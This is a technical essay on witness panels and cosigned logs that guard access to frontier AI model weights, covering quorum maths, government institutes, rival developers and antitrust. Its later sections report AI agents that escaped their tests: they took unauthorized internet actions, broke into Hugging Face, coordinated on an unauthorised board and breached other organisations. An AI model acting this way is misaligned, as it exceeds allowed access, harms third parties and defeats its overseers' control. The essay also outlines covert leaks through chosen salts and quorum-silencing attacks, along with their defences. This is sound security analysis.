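*Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first built-in policy for real use, which names three witnesses operated by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. These are separate companies with the same parent. Rudberg calls this a weakness that future policies will probably reduce by adding more independent witnesses. The policy still protects against a break-in at one of the companies, but much less against a decision by the parent or pressure on it.

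Witnesses may also share a supplier. In a discussion on the Sigsum mailing list (2025), a user had written a 3-of-5 policy for software releases using witness devices kept by different people. A Sigsum developer replied that the policy was useful only to someone who trusted Google to some degree, because Google chose the custodians and controlled the software updates for all the devices. A faulty or malicious update could have compromised all five at once.

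A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Take a 4-of-5 rule, where a split view needs three bad witnesses, and give each witness a 5% chance of being compromised. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for witnesses. If the compromises are independent, the chance of three or more is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. Now suppose that A, B and C all answer to one government, which has a 5% chance of ordering them to sign a false version. One order captures three seats, and the chance rises to 5%, more than 40 times as high. If the government controls only A and B, it still needs one of the other three, and the chance is about 0.7%.

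If witnesses are independent, the same 5% chance of each being bad gives about a 23% chance of enough bad witnesses for a split view under 3-of-5, where one is enough, and about 0.4% under 5-of-7, where three are needed. The 5-of-7 figure is higher than the 4-of-5 figure, though 4-of-5 also requires three, because an attacker can choose them from seven witnesses instead of five. In every case, the attacker would also need the developer's signing key to carry out the split view.

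Shared facilities affect blocking in the same way. The table's figure for 4-of-5, 8.6 hours a year without a quorum, assumes that witnesses fail independently. If two of the five rent servers from the same hosting company, and that company is down 1% of the time, the figure rises to about 90 hours.

*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) offers a more exact way to treat common control. It starts from a list of fail-prone sets, which are groups of participants that may fail together, and cites a theorem that a safe and available quorum rule exists only if no three of these sets together include every participant. When any f participants may fail together, this again requires at least 3f + 1 participants.

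On a panel where A, B and C answer to one government and D and E are independent, the fail-prone sets are {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}. Together these sets cover the panel, so no quorum rule can work. To survive a refusal by the government's three witnesses, the rule must accept D and E alone. To survive a refusal by D, it must accept some combination of A, B, C and E. These two quorums can share only E, and if E is bad, it can sign conflicting versions of the log.

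With A, B and C counted as a single vote, the panel has three votes, but it needs four to withstand one bad vote. The developer must find another independent witness. A rule requiring three of the four votes will then work.

Some policy formats can express such groups directly. A participant on the Sigsum mailing list sketched a policy in which group X needs signatures from two of its three witnesses and group Y needs a signature from any one of its three. The rule for group Y fails if the group is meant to count as a single vote. The developer could send one version of the log to one Y witness and a contradictory version to another, and the group would appear to have approved both even if all its members were honest. The split-view formula also applies inside a group, so a group of three should require at least two signatures.

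### When the quorum is missing

If too few witnesses sign, a verifier that follows a fail-open rule instead of a fail-closed one lets access continue and raises an alarm.

Sigsum's tools fail closed. The program that submits an entry keeps querying the log until it has enough cosignatures, and the program that checks the result rejects a proof with too few. A user can turn this requirement off by writing "quorum none" in the policy. The user with the 3-of-5 policy asked why the policy should not require all five signatures, and a Sigsum developer answered that one offline device would then hold up the next release.

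For an AI developer, a missing quorum would take effect gradually, because servers that already hold the decrypted weights keep running. If 1% of the servers restart every hour and cannot reload the weights, about a fifth will be out of use after a day.

A fail-closed design lets any blocking group stop the weights from being used. Under a 4-of-5 rule, any two witnesses can do this, whether through malice, a court order or a shared power cut. If a verifier requires one particular witness, such as one run by a regulator, that witness can block use alone.

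The developer's log also becomes a single point of failure. When Benjamin (2025) presented the certificate design in *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, Ben Laurie, a co-author of the standard for certificate logs, objected that it still required each issuer to run a highly available log, one of the hardest problems in the field. He preferred several unreliable logs that could take over from one another. Benjamin answered that a slow log only delays a certificate. Previously, a log that missed its deadline could leave a valid certificate in use with nobody monitoring it. For a weight-access log, too, delay is better than unmonitored access, until the delay stops the business.

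Fail-open protects the service but gives a thief a second method of attack. Instead of corrupting enough witnesses to sign a false version, the thief can silence enough of them to break the quorum, take the weights while the rule is suspended, and rewrite the latest entries before the witnesses return. The number of witnesses the thief must corrupt or silence is then the smaller of 2k − n and n − k + 1, which falls from three to two for 4-of-5 but stays at three for 5-of-7. Even 5-of-7 loses some protection, because silencing a witness is usually easier than corrupting it. Flooding its server with traffic may be enough.

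The alarm has to reach someone outside the company, or management could ignore it. It also must not go off too often. Under a fail-open rule that required all five signatures, no witness could block anything, but with each witness online 99% of the time, the alarm would be on for about 18 days a year, and staff would soon stop investigating it.

The developer can apply different rules to different kinds of access. Exporting the weights, making a new backup or letting a person read the raw file can usually wait a few hours, and these are the actions a thief needs, so the system should block them when fewer than four of the five witnesses sign. Reloading a model on an already approved server is more urgent and gives an attacker less, so the machine could accept three signatures instead of four for, say, six hours while it alerts the overseers. During those hours, two bad witnesses could block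 the normal quorum and then help create a split view under the weaker rule, so overseers should collect and compare all five checkpoints as soon as the witnesses return.

Proof of tampering should stop access under either rule. If the key-release machine receives two signed checkpoints of the same size but with different roots, it can verify the signatures itself and refuse every request until the overseers have investigated. A witness cannot produce such a pair alone, so this safeguard gives a hostile witness no extra veto.

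## Government AI safety institutes as witnesses

Several governments run institutes that test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities. They are natural candidates for a witness panel because their staff already deal with the developers and they sell no competing product. But putting an institute on the panel also gives its government a seat, and that government may one day want the record changed.

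### What three institutes can demand

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a science ministry. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

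| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | The Commission can demand it |
| Power to fine a developer | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Closest link to an intelligence agency | National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ | Joint guidance with a centre at the NSA | None of its own; member states run the spy agencies |

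Developers have cooperated with the UK and American institutes, although neither can compel them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 and that the American one made voluntary testing agreements with developers. The terms of such cooperation are not always public. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

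The institutes' budgets differ widely. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would put the British figure near $80 million. A witness server is cheap, but someone has to be on call in case it fails at night. Five engineers on a rota, at an assumed $200,000 each, would cost $1 million a year, which is a tenth of CAISI's budget and little more than 1% of the UK institute's. One rota could serve the logs of every developer, though.

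CAISI also lacks a permanent head. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since, so a developer seeking a ten-year witness agreement in November would have had no permanent director to sign it with.

### What an institute brings to a panel

An institute's staff do not profit when a developer's launch fails or its reputation suffers. They answer to ministers and legislators, who can ask in public why an alarm was ignored. An institute is also less likely than a small company to go bankrupt several years into the log's operation.

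Governments can put staff through national security vetting, which matters because an attacker may find it easier to recruit a witness's administrator than to break into its server. Institutes can also get warnings from intelligence agencies, for example that foreign hackers are targeting witnesses, whereas a nonprofit might discover a break-in only when something stops working. In the United States, CAISSI already works with security agencies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing, which CAISSI wrote with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. The practices for developers include confirming that they have contained an AI agent before letting it resume work, and notifying the government.

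An institute's partners may have commercial interests even if the institute has none. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test from Scale AI, a data company. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The test doesn't involve access logs, but an institute that hired such a partner to run its witness server could give a rival developer access to its signing key.

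An institute that tests models also holds more sensitive access than any witness needs. In Google-funded work, Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of letting outsiders evaluate models, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the job. They examine six kinds of access, from querying a model to inspecting its internals, and witnessing requires none of them. If a developer already trusts an institute with its unreleased models, sending the institute hashes adds little risk. But Hurel and colleagues studied private evaluators and excluded government regulators, so their ratings don't indicate how carefully an institute runs its own systems.

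### The UK institute's test runs

The UK institute has published some evidence on that point. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) had taken actions on the internet that it had not authorized during its own test runs. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 5% to 14%.

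These figures describe how well the institute contained the systems it was testing, which is a much harder job than running a witness because a witness server repeats one short procedure and never runs an AI model. Better-funded organisations have had containment failures too. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The failure still matters for witnessing, because an agent that can reach the internet from a test machine may also be able to reach the institute's other machines, one of which could hold the witness's signing key. An institute should therefore run its witness on separate hardware, with separate administrator accounts, on a network that its test systems cannot reach. It should keep the key in a device that signs checkpoints and never exports the key. Overseers should ask to inspect this arrangement before they appoint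 the institute.

Publishing the count is a point in the institute's favour, because an organisation that looks for its own failures and reports them will probably handle a failed consistency proof better than one with no reported incidents, which may not have looked. CAISI, by contrast, had stopped publishing its research, AP reported in November 2026. Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared.

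### Changes of mandate and disclosure laws

A witness has to commit for years, but a government can redirect an institute in weeks. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The same year, the US government refocused CAISI on national security, and its duties included looking for hidden vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems. Neither change would have stopped an institute from checking hashes, but a later one might, and a minister who considered witnessing a distraction could order the institute to stop.

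Politicians can also change whom an institute answers to. Two former officials told AP, on condition of anonymity, that a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the tech industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

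A cosignature is harder to influence than a research report because it either verifies or it doesn't, so an aide can't soften its wording. An aide could still ask the institute to withhold a failed proof. Publishing every checkpoint automatically limits this risk because nobody has to decide whether to report the failure. If the institute starts reporting to someone new, the developer's overseers could also treat that as a change of witness, review the appointment, and keep the institute only if they approve it again.

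Developers also worry about disclosure laws, because anyone, including a competitor, can ask a public body for its records. Britain, the United States and the EU all allow officials to withhold commercially sensitive material, but officials decide this after a request arrives, and a court may overrule them. The risk is small for a plain witness, because a requester would learn little from its files on a padded and salted log except when the logging system was down. If the institute already publishes all checkpoints, there is nothing left to request. An institute acting as a mirror would be much more exposed, because it would hold copies of the entries and could face requests and parliamentary inquiries about them for years.

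The same laws protect a state's secrets more firmly than a company's. Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives an absolute exemption to anything the intelligence agencies supplied to a public body. If GCHQ asked the institute to keep quiet about an inconsistency, a journalist's request under the Act would not reveal that it had done so.

### The regulator as witness

The AI Office enforces the AI Act against the same companies whose logs it would witness. The Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity and to report serious incidents, so a company whose model weights are stolen may also face enforcement action from the Office.

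If a developer's logging system failed for six hours, any witness would notice the missing checkpoints. As a witness, the AI Office would also gain evidence that the company's security was inadequate, without having asked for it. Under the Act, the Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose when it demands information, but a seat on the panel would let it collect some information without doing so. The company's lawyers would then have a reason to recommend logging as little as possible, which would harm the log in a way that no witness can detect.

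A seat would also give the regulator an informal power to stop the company's business. The Act has a formal procedure for making a company restrict or withdraw a model, and the company can contest it. Under a fail-closed 4-of-5 rule, if one other witness were unavailable, the regulator could get a similar result by not replying. Even if it never did this, the company would have to consider the possibility in every dispute.

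If the case went to court, the regulator would rely on a log it had vouched for, and the defence could argue that the prosecuting authority had helped make its own evidence. If the regulator's witness software had malfunctioned, the regulator would also be investigating its own mistake.

Still, a regulator has strong reasons to want the record intact and is hard for a developer to dismiss. Unlike a university or nonprofit, it can also follow up an alarm with a legal demand for the entries. It keeps these advantages if it receives checkpoints but its signature does not count towards the quorum. It then cannot block access to the weights or help approve a false log, but a developer that rewrote the log would have to explain why it doesn't match the older checkpoint in the regulator's files.

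One checkpoint a day would be enough for this purpose. The regulator would then hold a commitment to the record that is never more than 24 hours old, and it would not see short outages. The developer's overseers could reserve more frequent checkpoints for the witnesses whose signatures count.

The British and American institutes cannot impose fines, so they do not have this conflict in the same form. An institute could develop the conflict if a future law gave it enforcement powers, and it should then give up its counted seat.

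### The home state's institute

A home government usually wants to catch foreign thieves, as the developer's overseers do. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. According to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton argued that falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, which includes the FBI and the National Security Division and is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists misuse by foreign states among its targets. An alarm from an American institute could therefore reach investigators within hours.

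The home institute is much less useful when its own government has something to hide. For example, a defence agency may secretly arrange with the developer's management to get a copy of the weights for military or intelligence work. Governments can also use secret orders to compel developers to hand over weights, which a later section covers. The company and the government would then both want the entry removed from the log, and the home institute would be the witness least able to object. A theft could put the institute in the same position if the news would embarrass the government, for instance just before a summit.

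Events since October have made it harder to treat CAISSI as separate from the White House. On October 12, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Three days later, the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The force commissioned the president's science advisers to report on risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects, but its members reportedly did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to warn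 the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

If these plans go ahead, the office that receives breach reports, the officials who decide how to respond, and a CAISSI witness could all answer to the White House. If a developer chose CAISSI, the NSA and a national laboratory as witnesses, the three would effectively count as one independent witness.

### An ally's institute

A US president cannot give orders to the UK institute, which makes it a better check on the American government than CAISI is. But the two countries share intelligence closely, and British ministers might agree to an American request that they would refuse from anyone else.

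With five independent witnesses, the earlier 4-of-5 panel had about a 0.12% chance of a split view. Suppose instead that CAISSI holds one seat and the UK institute another, and that the UK institute would go along with half of the improper orders CAISSI received. The chance rises to about 0.4%. If the UK institute went along with all of them, the chance would be about 0.7%, as for any two seats under common control. These numbers are again illustrative, but an ally's seat is worth having even if the ally sometimes complies.

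Dependence on the developer may be the greater problem. The UK institute tests models because companies let it, and it could lose access to a company's next model if it raised an alarm about that company's log. Its managers would therefore feel some pressure to accept an innocent explanation for an inconsistency in the log. Publishing checkpoints automatically helps here too, because other people would see the inconsistency whatever the managers decided. The institute could also separate the witness team from the team that negotiates access.

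Allies have interests of their own too. A country without a leading developer may want a copy of someone else's model, and its institute's testing work could bring it closer to getting one than witnessing would. A smaller ally may be less of a worry and could still afford to act as a witness. Canada, for example, launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. An American developer could also appoint the AI Office as an uncounted witness, adding a foreign body that neither CAISI nor the UK institute can direct.

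### A rival state's institute

Arms control provides a precedent for having a Chinese institute witness an American developer's log, even though China is one of the states most likely to want the weights. Adversaries have long accepted arms control checks that neither side could fake. A Chinese institute has no reason to help an American company and its government hide something, and the developer can't threaten it with the loss of a contract. In return, an American institute could witness a Chinese developer's log. If one side refused to sign or raised false alarms, the other could do the same.

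*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers how the United States and China could check each other's AI work. Many of its methods depend on computing facilities that both sides trust, which the report calls a tall order, or on chips that may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. Cosigning requires neither, because each side can run its own witness with its own computer and key.

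Whether the rival should have a counted seat depends on who is trying to falsify the log. The same 4-of-5 panel, with a 5% chance of each ordinary witness being bad, gives these figures:

| Who wants a false log | Witness certain to be bad | Chance of three bad witnesses, fifth seat held by an ordinary witness | Chance of three bad witnesses, fifth seat held by the rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
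| The home government | Its own institute | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| The rival state's spies | The rival's institute, if it has a seat | 0.12% | 1.4% |

The calculation assumes that the rival's institute would never help the home government. Giving that institute a seat halves the danger from the home government but multiplies the danger from the rival's spies by twelve. On these numbers, a counted seat is worthwhile only if overseers think the home government is about twice as likely as the rival to attempt such a thing, and few American developers or officials would think so.

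An uncounted seat avoids most of this trade-off. The rival's spies gain no extra signature for a false log, and the home government cannot erase the rival's copies of the old checkpoints, so anyone who compares them with a rewritten log will find the contradiction.

Even an uncounted witness receives a steady stream of data from inside the developer's network, and that data could carry hidden messages. A similar problem arose in arms control. In 1978 American officials considered a scheme to let the Soviet Union verify how many of 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles without learning which ones. Each message needed a signature that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons later recounted that such signatures turned out to have room for hidden messages. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

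Checkpoints have a similar weakness. An insider who can choose the salts could try about a million of them until the new root hash starts with 20 bits of his choice. A colluding witness would read those bits, while every other witness would see an ordinary hash. At one checkpoint every ten seconds, he could send two bits a second. A one-terabyte file of weights would take more than 120,000 years to leak this way, but a 256-bit decryption key would take 13 checkpoints, or just over two minutes. To prevent this, the developer's software can compute each salt from a stored secret and the entry's position in the log, which leaves the insider far less to choose and lets an inspector check the salts later. A separate machine should also verify each proof before it leaves the network, because a colluding witness would accept a false proof that contains data instead of hashes. Sending the rival one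 checkpoint a day would greatly slow any remaining leak.

Mutual witnessing can also collapse for unrelated reasons. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. If a rival held a counted seat on a 4-of-5 panel and withdrew, all four remaining witnesses would have to sign every time. If each were online 99% of the time, the developer would lack a quorum for about 14 days a year until it found a replacement. The withdrawal of an uncounted witness would not affect the quorum.

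China has a possible counterpart to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research bodies formed in 2025. The diplomatic basis for exchanging witnesses is thin. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue that would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both sides. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, before Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named shared practices for testing advanced models among the dialogue's aims.

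Trump and Xi Jinping met there for an hour on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks. Bessent later described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. None of these accounts describes a formal session of the dialogue. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. Trump has also said he opposes "globalist regulation" of AI.

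A treaty on mutual witnessing therefore looks remote, but the incident channel could use a small version of it. Suppose a criminal group steals an American model and the US government warns its Chinese counterpart. Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans had invented the theft to cover an operation of their own. If a Chinese witness already held the checkpoint from the day of the theft, the developer could open the relevant entry and prove that it had been in the log since then. This would rule out a record made up afterwards, but not a false entry written at the time, and it would not show that the log was complete. To be sure of that, Chinese officials would have to trust the key-release machine inside an American data centre, and American officials would have to trust one in China.

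## Rival AI developers as witnesses

A developer can also ask its competitors to act as witnesses. A competitor already has engineers on call at night, so it would not need the five-person rota that would take up a tenth of CAISI's budget. It has its own weights to guard and employs people who understand cryptographic logs. It does not depend on the developer for contracts or access to models, and it may win customers if the developer's misconduct is exposed. It also has a log that needs witnesses, so the two could sign for each other without payment.

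Certificate authorities, the companies that issue website certificates, compete with one another too. The team behind Google's Chrome browser plans to make them keep copies of one another's logs.

### Chrome's plan for certificate authorities

DeBlasio (2026), writing for the Chrome team in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, said that the web has struggled for years to find enough logging capacity because "there are few incentives to operate a CT log" (CT is Certificate Transparency, the existing system of public logs). Log operators pay for storage and staff, while most of the benefit goes to website owners and their visitors.

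Under the new plan, a certificate that carries its own signatures needs one from the authority that issued it and one from a mirror run by a different organisation. If one organisation did both jobs, a failure in its systems could hide the certificate from monitors. To ensure there are enough mirrors, Chrome's team expects every authority, at least at first, to run one that all the others can use.

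Slides on the design by Benjamin and colleagues listed four other choices in October 2025. Chrome could keep asking for two outside signatures, ask for one and let certificate authorities provide it, ask only for its own signature, or run the mirrors itself. Asking only for its own signature would have given the smallest certificates. By April 2026 the team had settled on using competitors, though DeBlasio cautioned that no detail was final.

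Authorities that want to join the trial have to contribute a mirror. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, set out what Chrome's monitoring will look for:

- at least 99% uptime over any 30 days, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime
- no more than three days in a row below 99.9%, which allows 86 seconds of downtime a day
- most of a mirror's checkpoints within a few minutes of the authority's latest one

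According to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), companies that hope to become certificate authorities under the new system could first prove their reliability by running mirrors for others. Some existing authorities already have relevant experience. Let's Encrypt, for example, has run public logs since 2019. Google plans to start the arrangement in early 2027, so it has no record in production yet.

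### What carries over

Certificate authorities publish their logs, so a competitor that mirrors one sees only what it could already download. An access log is secret, so a rival developer should act only as a plain witness. Benjamin and colleagues allow for private logs, such as those of a company that issues certificates only for its internal services, so developers could reuse the log format and much of the software.

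A plain witness cannot supply missing entries. This matters less on the web, where browser makers can react afterwards. If a certificate authority refuses to show the entry at position 5,000, browser makers can have their browsers reject the certificate at that position. Nobody can disable a stolen copy of the weights. A developer with rival witnesses therefore still needs a mirror that is not a competitor, so that investigators can read the entries.

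Developers should not copy Chrome's quorum either. Chrome requires only one outside signature, so a split view is possible even if every mirror is honest. On the web, monitors would notice it because they can download both copies. With an access log, only the developer's overseers could notice it, and only if they collected the checkpoints.

Chrome's team decides which certificate authorities the browser trusts, so it can make mirroring a condition of staying in business. No company has that power over frontier developers. A regulator could apply similar pressure, and so could an insurer that covers several developers. Without such pressure, two developers will witness each other's logs only as long as both want to.

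### Whether a rival will speak up

Certificate authorities criticise each other in public, and the target sometimes objects. Holland, general counsel of the certificate authority Sectigo, describes one such dispute in *DigiCert*, a thread on the public bug tracker of the browser maker Mozilla. Sectigo's chief compliance officer had questioned how a competitor, DigiCert, dealt with a court order that affected the revocation of a certificate. In November 2024 DigiCert's lawyers wrote to Sectigo, citing laws on advertising and disparagement. They raised the prospect of legal action and said they expected Sectigo to ensure the statements did not continue. Sectigo refused and later published the letter.

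DigiCert replied that it had not wanted to chill debate but had worried that people were posting half-truths to sway public opinion and keep cases open. It said it had taken no further action after Sectigo's refusal. Several people in the thread still read the letter as a legal threat.

Holland argued that another critic, faced with the same letter, might stop asking questions. A rival developer has lawyers, so it would be harder to silence than a small nonprofit. But DigiCert also had a point, because an audience cannot easily tell honest criticism from sabotage when the critic stands to profit. Cosigning largely solves this problem, because two contradictory checkpoints signed with the developer's key prove the accusation no matter who publishes them. The witness agreement should therefore let every witness publish signed checkpoints without the developer's consent.

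### Reciprocity and silence

When two developers witness each other's logs, each may obtain evidence against the other. Suppose A and B have each caught the other sending a checkpoint that contradicts an earlier one. Assume, for illustration, that a developer loses 10 units of business when someone exposes it, and that its rival gains 3 of them. The table lists A's result first.

| | B reports A | B keeps quiet |
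|---|---|---|
| A reports B | −7, −7 | +3, −10 |
| A keeps quiet | −10, +3 | 0, 0 |

If the two companies faced this choice only once, each would do better by reporting, whatever the other did, and both frauds would come out. But witnesses deal with each other for years. Each company can expect that if it reports the other now, the other will report it later, so both may keep quiet without discussing it.

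Most years, a developer would have nothing to hide. Let q be the chance that it has something to hide in a given year, and d the chance that the arrangement lasts another year. Suppose that A catches B. By reporting, A gains 3 now, but from then on both companies report whatever they find. In each later year, A expects to lose 10q from its own exposures and gain 3q from B's, a net loss of 7q. The expected number of later years is d / (1 − d), so A keeps quiet if

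3 ≤ 7q × d / (1 − d)

If two developers witness each other's logs and the arrangement has a 90% chance of continuing each year, each can expect it to last nine more years. A company that thinks it will have something to hide one year in ten would gain 3 units now by reporting its rival but lose 6.3 later, so it keeps quiet. A company that expects this one year in fifty would lose only about 1.3 later, so it reports. The break-even point is having something to hide in a little under 5% of years. Mutual witnessing is therefore most reliable between developers with good security, which need it least.

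Adding an independent witness does not solve this by itself. If a nonprofit on both panels exposes half of all frauds anyway, A's report adds half as much and A's silence protects it half as well, so the balance stays the same. A penalty for silence does change the balance. If a witness loses 2 units whenever a fraud it kept quiet about comes out, a company with something to hide one year in ten gains 2.5 units at once by reporting and loses 2.25 later, so it reports. The developers' overseers can impose such a penalty by removing the witness or publishing its failure. They can also have every witness publish its checkpoints automatically, so that the company no longer decides whether to report.

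A rival that refuses to sign a contradictory checkpoint but doesn't report it does less harm than one that signs it. The silent rival still counts as an honest witness in the quorum calculation, so it doesn't help the fraud reach a quorum. But the overseers lose its warning that someone with the log's key attempted the fraud.

B can also punish A more quietly, by refusing to sign A's checkpoints and blaming an outage. If A lost 4 units as a result, reporting B would leave A worse off even if A had nothing to hide. The panel should be set up so that A loses little by ignoring this threat. On a 4-of-5 panel, a year-long refusal would leave A without a quorum for about 14 days, as when a rival state withdraws. If overseers replace the witness within a week, the expected time without a quorum is under seven hours.

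Retaliation is harder still in a ring, where A witnesses B's log, B witnesses C's and C witnesses A's. If A reports B, B can't refuse A's checkpoints or publish evidence about A's log, because B doesn't witness it. B would need help from C, which gains customers when A is in trouble. A pact of silence would need all three companies, and any of them could end it. The ring works only if overseers assign the witnesses, because developers that chose their own could go back to pairing off.

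### Competition law

Rivals that exchange data continuously also have to consider antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, lawyers for four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow their AI development, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They date most of the coordination to September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive published an essay urging the industry to slow down and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

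Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* does not discuss access logs, but it indicates which exchanges between rival developers carry more antitrust risk. It compares cooperation on AI safety with sharing cyber threat information, which American antitrust agencies said in a 2014 policy statement was unlikely to cause concern if well designed. Exchanges about vulnerabilities, incidents and defensive techniques resemble that kind of sharing. Discussions of model capabilities, release timing, training investment or the pace of development are more likely to raise concerns.

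A witness that reports a rewritten log is sharing information about an incident. But the size of an unpadded log can reveal a coming launch, so two developers that cosigned each other's unpadded logs would be sharing release timing, perhaps every hour. Padding the logs therefore protects both developers legally as well as commercially. Their agreement should also exclude product managers and limit contact to the engineers who run the witnesses.

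If insurers or regulators began to insist on cosigned logs, the large developers could also keep a newcomer out by signing only for each other. If two of them agreed to stop signing for a third, they could be accused of a boycott. Chrome's plan avoids much of this problem by requiring each authority's mirror to serve all the others. Developers could likewise promise to witness the log of any developer that meets published technical terms.

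Developers that want more certainty can describe the arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. A business-review letter might persuade a court, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

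Congress may provide some protection, but not necessarily in time or of the right kind. One proposal, which Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. An alarm about a log rewritten to hide theft by a Chinese company might qualify. Routine cosigning probably would not, and neither would an alarm about a manager hiding an embarrassing mistake. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill in late November, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information expires on December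 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

AI companies have also asked for a much broader antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Mutual witnessing should not need one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks without needing an antitrust waiver.

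Those talks could lead to an agreement on witnessing. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relayed a report that the companies were working on a joint standards body. Such a body could write the technical terms and test witnesses by sending them a contradictory checkpoint. It should not sit on its members' witness panels, because the companies that fund it could control what it signs.

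### When a rival's own agents attack

Two frontier developers learned in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. From July 11 to 13, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The nonprofit METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and that they coordinated on an unauthorised message board. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, the Anadolu Agency reported.

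None of the managers appears to have wanted these attacks. That weakens the usual protections against a hostile witness, because contract penalties deter a company but not an agent that has escaped its test environment. The company may not know its agents are responsible. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its agents as the likely attackers, and by then the victim had publicly disclosed the attack.

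If escaped agents controlled a rival's witness server for that week, the chance of a split view on the illustrative 4-of-5 panel would rise from 0.12% to 1.4%, the same increase as when a hostile state's institute holds a seat. Someone with the developer's signing key would still have to take part in creating the split view.

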